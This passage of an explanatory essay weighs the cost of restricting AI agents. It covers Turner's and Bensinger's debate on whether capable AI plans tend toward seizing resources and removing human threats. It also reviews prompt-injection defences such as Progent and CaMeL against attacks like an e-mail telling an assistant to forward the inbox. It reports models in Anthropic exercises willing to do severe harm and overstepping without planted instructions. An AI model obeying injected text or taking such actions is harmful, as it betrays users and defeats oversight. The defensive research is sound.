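where V is the true expected value of an action. An action then counts as harmful only if it is worse than doing nothing. If being stranded is worth 0 to the traveller, an overpriced slow train is worth 2 and a good train is worth 8, the slow train has a cost of zero. The definition doesn't register the 6 points she loses by not getting the good one.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans or in how agents choose them

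People who argue for restriction assume that an agent might otherwise choose a harmful plan. In 2026, Alex Turner, a researcher who has worked on power-seeking in AI, argued that the existence of dangerous plans doesn't determine which plan an agent will choose. He says the choice also depends on how the agent generates and selects plans, including its goals, its habits and any restrictions on its search. Some writers instead hold that advanced AI is dangerous because of the plans that exist, whatever the AI system is like.

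He compares a system that always chooses the plan with the highest chance of success with one that considers only safe plans. The difference gives a definition of the *cost of restriction*, which Turner calls the alignment tax:

cost = highest chance of success among all plans − highest chance of success among safe plans

If the traveller's best chance of arriving on time is 95 percent with the €400 ticket and 90 percent with a permitted one, the restriction lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points. If every successful plan is harmful, as in a task that is harmful in itself, the agent loses its entire chance of success. If the best plan is already safe, it loses nothing. The size of the loss depends on the world, but the agent determines whether to accept it. In practice the loss may be larger, because a restriction may also exclude safe plans by mistake. Researchers can measure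 the loss by running an agent with and without the restriction.

Turner also separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, instrumental convergence, is that most *goals* give an agent reason to seek things like power. Gallow tested this claim with random desires. The second, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most *plans* that achieve some very difficult goal are dangerous. Both claims depend on an assumption about how the agent decides. Turner's earlier paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), analyses several decision rules, including a quantilizer whose starting distribution gives all options equal probability. Such a distribution contains no information about which options people trust, so it can't provide the protection that Taylor wanted from γ.

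Rob Bensinger gives the opposing view in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023). He asks readers to imagine a plan drawn at random from all the plans that could be written down, with the odds weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed at something extraordinarily difficult, such as inventing a way to run a detailed copy of a human brain at high speed on a computer. He thinks carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

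He argues that a plan that difficult usually involves gaining knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. He also thinks the plan is more likely to succeed if it includes taking control of resources and removing threats. People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI system. He concludes that "the danger is in the cognitive work", not in some special feature of agents.

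Turner replies that drawing plans at random and weighting them by length is itself an assumption about how an AI system selects plans. Separately from this thought experiment, Bensinger argues that current training methods produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of very capable humans. He also says that a safe system would need to draw on a much narrower set of plans that was still powerful enough for the task. This is close to the case for restriction, but he doubts that anyone can build such a system, or inspect a neural network well enough to verify that it considers only approved topics.

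The remaining disagreement is largely about training. In the discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Quintin Pope argues that training does not sample randomly from all the networks that perform well, and that learning from human data gives AI systems somewhat human-like tendencies. Another participant answers that AI systems' plans may still differ from human plans far more than people's plans differ from each other. A reader of Turner's essay suggests that dangerous plans might be so common that most ways of building a capable AI system would lead to them. The reader compares this to shutting an opening between two containers of gas, which will almost never trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side. A clever device could do it, but "very few arrangements are like that" is still a good explanation of why ordinary attempts fail.

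Turner accepts as a reasonable conjecture the weaker claim that training a system very hard for success will by default lead it to select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. In Anthropic's replicated exercise, two newer models were willing to do severe harm much less often than Claude Mythos 5, which is some evidence that the choice of system matters. But all three models came from one company, and the newer models' rate was still high.

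These exercises are also much easier than the tasks Bensinger has in mind. People know most of the good plans for booking a train, so they can write an allowlist that leaves few of them out. Nobody knows how to run a human brain on a computer, so a designer who wanted to permit only the safe ways of doing it would have to recognise them before anyone had found one that works.

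## Tests of restricted agents: what they gain and lose

Most measurements of what agents lose when they are restricted come from computer security. A language-model agent that reads e-mails and web pages may follow instructions in them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and one defence is to limit the agent to actions that its task requires. To test the defence, they measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes and how often it carries out instructions they have planted, both with and without the limits.

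Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Pay the plumber's invoice. It's in my e-mail." The assistant can search, read, send and delete e-mails, make payments and change the user's bank password. One message in the inbox contains an instruction for the assistant to forward all the user's e-mail to a stranger.

### Paying an invoice under four designs

The simplest design is the *tool filter* in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 tasks involving e-mail, banking, travel and workplace chat. Before the assistant reads any messages, the model names the tools it expects to need, in this case those for searching, reading and paying. A program then removes the others. The assistant can pay the invoice but can't forward the inbox, because it has no tool for sending e-mail. It could still pay the wrong account, since the filter doesn't limit how it uses the remaining tools. In 17 percent of the benchmark's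 test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the harmful task.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the details of each tool call as well:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy. The assistant may search for and read messages from the plumber, and nothing else.
2. The assistant finds the invoice, which is for €240.
3. The model proposes an update to the policy that allows a payment of €240 to the account on the invoice.
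4. A logic program compares the two policies and finds that the new one allows something the old one did not. The update therefore needs approval.
5. After the user approves, the assistant pays. If it tries to forward the inbox, the system blocks the call, because no rule allows it.

If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

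An e-mail might fool the model into proposing permission to forward the inbox, but the comparison would flag this as an expansion.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, fixes the plan in advance. One model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that finds the plumber's latest invoice, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and supplies the two values. Ordinary software runs the program and can check each call against security rules. The program may include branches, such as "if there is no invoice, tell the user". The contents of the inbox can determine which branch runs, but they can't add a new one.

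*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, of which the *action selector* is the most restrictive. The model may only pick from a fixed list of actions, such as "pay the latest invoice from a saved supplier" or "list unpaid invoices". Ordinary code carries out the action, and the results never go back to the model, so no e-mail can influence the model. But if the plumber is not yet a saved supplier, the list contains no suitable action.

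An agent built on any of the first three designs would fulfill a convincing forged payment request, unless someone had also limited which accounts can receive money. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot prevent this kind of attack, because the task permits the harmful action.

### The cost when tasks are predictable

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the tool filter lowered the share of successful attacks from more than 45 percent with no defence to 7.5 percent. In Shi and colleagues' version of the test, Progent lowered the share from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the share from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

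The approval step contributed little to these results, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by approving every expansion automatically. The initial policy alone, with no later updates, brought successful attacks on AgentDojo down to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came from a model that wrote sensible rules before it had read anything untrusted. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

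Several later systems build on the same idea. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), MiniScope identifies which permissions include others and enforces a set for each task, while AgenTRIM narrows the list of tools at every step. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that its permission checks lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

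Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses with newer models. In their tests, a coordinating agent divided each task among specialised agents, all of which used CaMeL. The tests included office tasks from AgentDojo and industrial tasks involving questions about equipment such as chillers.

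| Model | Office tasks completed, without / with CaMeL | Industrial tasks completed, without / with CaMeL | Successful attacks, without / with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% / 84.4% | 88.4% / 67.0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% / 73.2% | 87.5% / 82.1% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% / 38.1% | 81.2% / 64.3% | 36.1% / 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% / 42.3% | 75.9% / 55.4% | 24.6% / 0.4% |
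| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% / 13.4% | 64.3% / 20.5% | 2.1% / 0% |

Fable 5 refused some office tasks, possibly because it recognised a security test, and its figures exclude them. The few attacks that still succeeded did so because the coordinator had copied untrusted text into its instructions to another agent. A stricter version that passes such text separately also stopped these attacks, but it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate on office tasks to 66 percent and GPT-4.1's to 24.7 percent.

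Stronger models generally lost less, presumably because they are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen. But GPT-5.5 lost 13 points on the office tasks, even though none of the attacks had succeeded against it before it was restricted. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that tougher attacks might have succeeded. *Bounded Agents* cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models complied at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent.

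Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on how often the agent meets an attack and what a successful one costs. A restriction that stops every attack is worthwhile if

a × s × H > c × V

where a is the share of tasks that contain an attack, s is the chance that the attack succeeds against an unrestricted agent, H is the harm it does, c is the cost of restriction and V is the value of a completed task. Suppose, with invented figures, that one task in 1,000 contains an attack, 5 percent of attacks succeed, the restriction lowers completion by 13 points and a completed task is worth €2. The restriction then pays for itself if a successful attack does more than €5,200 of damage. That is conceivable for an assistant with access to a bank account, but unlikely for one that only sorts holiday photographs.

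### Impossible tasks and wrongly blocked actions

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing any data. For example, if a bank asks for a code it has just emailed, an unrestricted agent can go back to the inbox and fetch it, but an agent with a fixed plan can do so only if the plan allowed for the request.

Some plans ran to the end but used the wrong data. When an agent could not find records for the exact machine or dates requested, it sometimes returned records for similar ones, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution. The invoice assistant might similarly fail to find this month's invoice and pay last month's a second time.

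*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 tasks among AgentDojo's 97 that require a change of plan, so failing all six would lower a design's score by at most about 6 points. GPT-5.5 lost more than twice that, which suggests that planning without seeing the data also causes failures on some tasks that an agent could in principle plan in advance.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 shopping, programming and household tasks that all require the agent to change its plan along the way. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a login instruction on a checkout page. DRIFT, in the last row of the table, starts with a plan but can approve some departures from it.

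| Restriction | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: successful attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

The completion figures are for runs without attacks. CaMeL's perfect security record means little here, because an agent that completes nothing has few chances to do harm. The tool filter often removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first but proved essential. Progent can add permissions during a task, but it had trouble assigning them accurately among the 27 to 39 tools in these tasks. Its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

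These results are close to a worst case. Li and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that an agent could plan in advance. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have counted as failing. An assistant that could say "I need to read one more e-mail to get the code" might have done better.

Fixed plans are particularly awkward for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner can't predict exactly what each screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such agents averaged 41.1 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 4.9 calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo. Nearly every call needed a branch for what might appear next, and when the planner had not foreseen a problem, one error led to others.

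### Questions, delays and preparation

A restriction can also take up the user's time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons made restriction look too costly in this respect. They counted a restricted agent as successful only if it finished without asking for approval. The unrestricted agents had no such handicap, although many products in real use ask before every action that matters. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure

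TCR@k = share of tasks completed with at most k approvals

An agent called Prudentia labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and needs approval for consequential actions only when untrusted data may have influenced them. It is also given the rules, so it can look for a plan that complies with them. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 percent of tasks without needing approval, compared with 24.3 percent for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action.

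Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one question may replace ten approvals. The invoice assistant could ask whether the message is the plumber's invoice, then pay it and send a receipt without asking again. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals for the whole benchmark and completed 73.2 percent of the tasks. An earlier system with the same security rules needed about 37 approvals and completed 75.7 percent.

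Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve only what they should. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but some users may have stopped reading them. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval, which would leave users more time for each one. But they had allowed most read-only tools in advance, and other settings might require more approvals.

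The checks take time and computation. Progent calls a model once to write the policy and again after each tool call to decide whether the policy might need updating, so a task with five tool calls needs at least six extra model calls. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, tested eight defences and found that those controlling an agent's actions could triple the cost of a task. None of the eight was reliable, useful and fast at once.

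*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) gives more detailed figures for a browsing agent that examines the elements of a web page one at a time. Over 1,091 harmless tasks, examining elements this way roughly doubled the cost of a task, but the median increase was only about a quarter of a cent. The delay matters more, since each element added about 2.6 seconds and a page section with 20 elements would take about 52 seconds.

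The restrictions also take work to prepare. For CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's results, because the planning model writes code to process those results before it sees any. This has to be done once for each set of tools. Progent can write its own policies, but an organisation that wants firm guarantees may write them by hand, which *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes as error-prone. With an action selector, most of the work is writing the list of actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss, case by case, what such an agent loses, but they don't measure it. For example, a customer-service chatbot would turn away any reasonable request that its developers hadn't anticipated.

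### When restriction helps the agent

Under Turner's definition, the loss from restriction can never be negative, because an unrestricted agent can also choose the best safe plan. But real agents often miss the best plan, and a shorter list of options can make the best one easier to find.

Kolluri and colleagues observed such a benefit on WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents. They tested four models on two websites. Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight combinations and the same number in the eighth. The largest gain was with o3-mini on a copy of Reddit, where the completion rate rose from 25 to 58.3 percent. No attacks succeeded against Prudentia, compared with 15 to 61 percent against the ordinary agent, and Prudentia never had to ask for approval. But the benchmark has only two ordinary tasks, commenting on a post and upvoting one, and neither requires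 the agent to read the post. The planted instructions also confused the ordinary agent, so some of Prudentia's advantage came from not seeing them.

Shorter tool lists can help even when nobody is attacking. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that showing a model 100 items instead of 10 lowered its accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points and used ten times as many tokens, although the longer list almost always included the right item. Unrelated labels also lowered the accuracy of the decision model Jev. Repantis and colleagues cite a system that cut running time on small devices by up to 70 percent by showing the model fewer tools.

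*TRACER* (2026) tested a program that selected 5 tools out of 128 at each step. Three of four models chose the right tool more often from these short lists than from the full one (GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points), and the fourth did about equally well with either. But on a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full list. The test supplied the correct earlier steps each time, so it doesn't show whether the models would have finished more tasks.

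Weaker models seem to benefit most from having fewer tools. In *InData* (2025), models answered questions about data using up to 100 tools. When the small model xLAM-1B was given only the tools it needed, its score on easy questions rose from 11.1 to 42.8 percent, while large models did better with all 100. The researchers took these short lists from known solutions, so a filter that has to predict which tools are relevant would probably help less.

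A shortlist limits an agent only if the software also refuses calls to tools that are not on it. If the shortlist is meant to improve accuracy, the agent can search for another tool when the listed ones don't suit, which avoids much of the harm from a bad shortlist. But someone has to decide whether the agent may have the extra tool if the shortlist is meant for security.

### Who decides what is relevant

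In most of these designs, a language model decides which actions belong to the task, and models are not very reliable at this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task required and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be more cautious might reduce the unneeded permissions, but it could easily make the model leave out required ones more often.

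Progent's designers try to keep untrusted text out of these decisions. The model writes the first policy before the assistant has read anything. When it later decides whether to consider an update, it sees which tool the assistant called, but it sees the result only if it goes on to write the update. This protects the policy from interference, but not from the model's own mistakes.

A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this possibility. If the plumber is already a saved supplier, the invoice assistant could be allowed to read the whole inbox but pay only saved suppliers, or to read only the plumber's messages but pay any account up to €300. Either set is enough, and neither contains the other. The first exposes more private correspondence, and the second puts more money at risk.

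MiniScope settles such cases by giving each permission a penalty and choosing the set with the lowest total penalty, so whoever assigns the penalties makes the choice between privacy and money. ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents choose needlessly powerful tools, excludes scenarios where it was unclear which tool was more powerful, so its scores provide little evidence about cases where people would disagree. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and proposes measuring wrongly refused actions, the burden on users and delays as well as attacks prevented.

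Nearly all of these tests involve agents that outsiders are trying to mislead. In the incidents Anthropic described, the models went too far without anyone planting instructions. Permission checks that run outside the model can help there too, because they block a forbidden call whatever the reason for it. *Bounded Agents* tested its checks by inserting the harmful call directly, as if an attacker had full control of the model. But when a model writes its own permissions, they may reflect any misunderstanding it has of the task. Claude Opus 4.7 believed a real company was part of its exercise, so if it had written its own permissions, it might have listed that company as a permitted target.

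The benchmarks also provide little evidence about long, open-ended work. Even the tasks in AgentDyn take only about seven steps on average. If a user asks an assistant to find out why the household spends so much on repairs and reduce the cost, the assistant may need to read old contracts, compare insurers, write to the landlord and negotiate with the plumber over several weeks. Neither the user nor the model can list those actions at the start. A policy broad enough to cover them all would also allow a great deal of harm, while a narrow one would force the assistant to keep asking the user to expand it.
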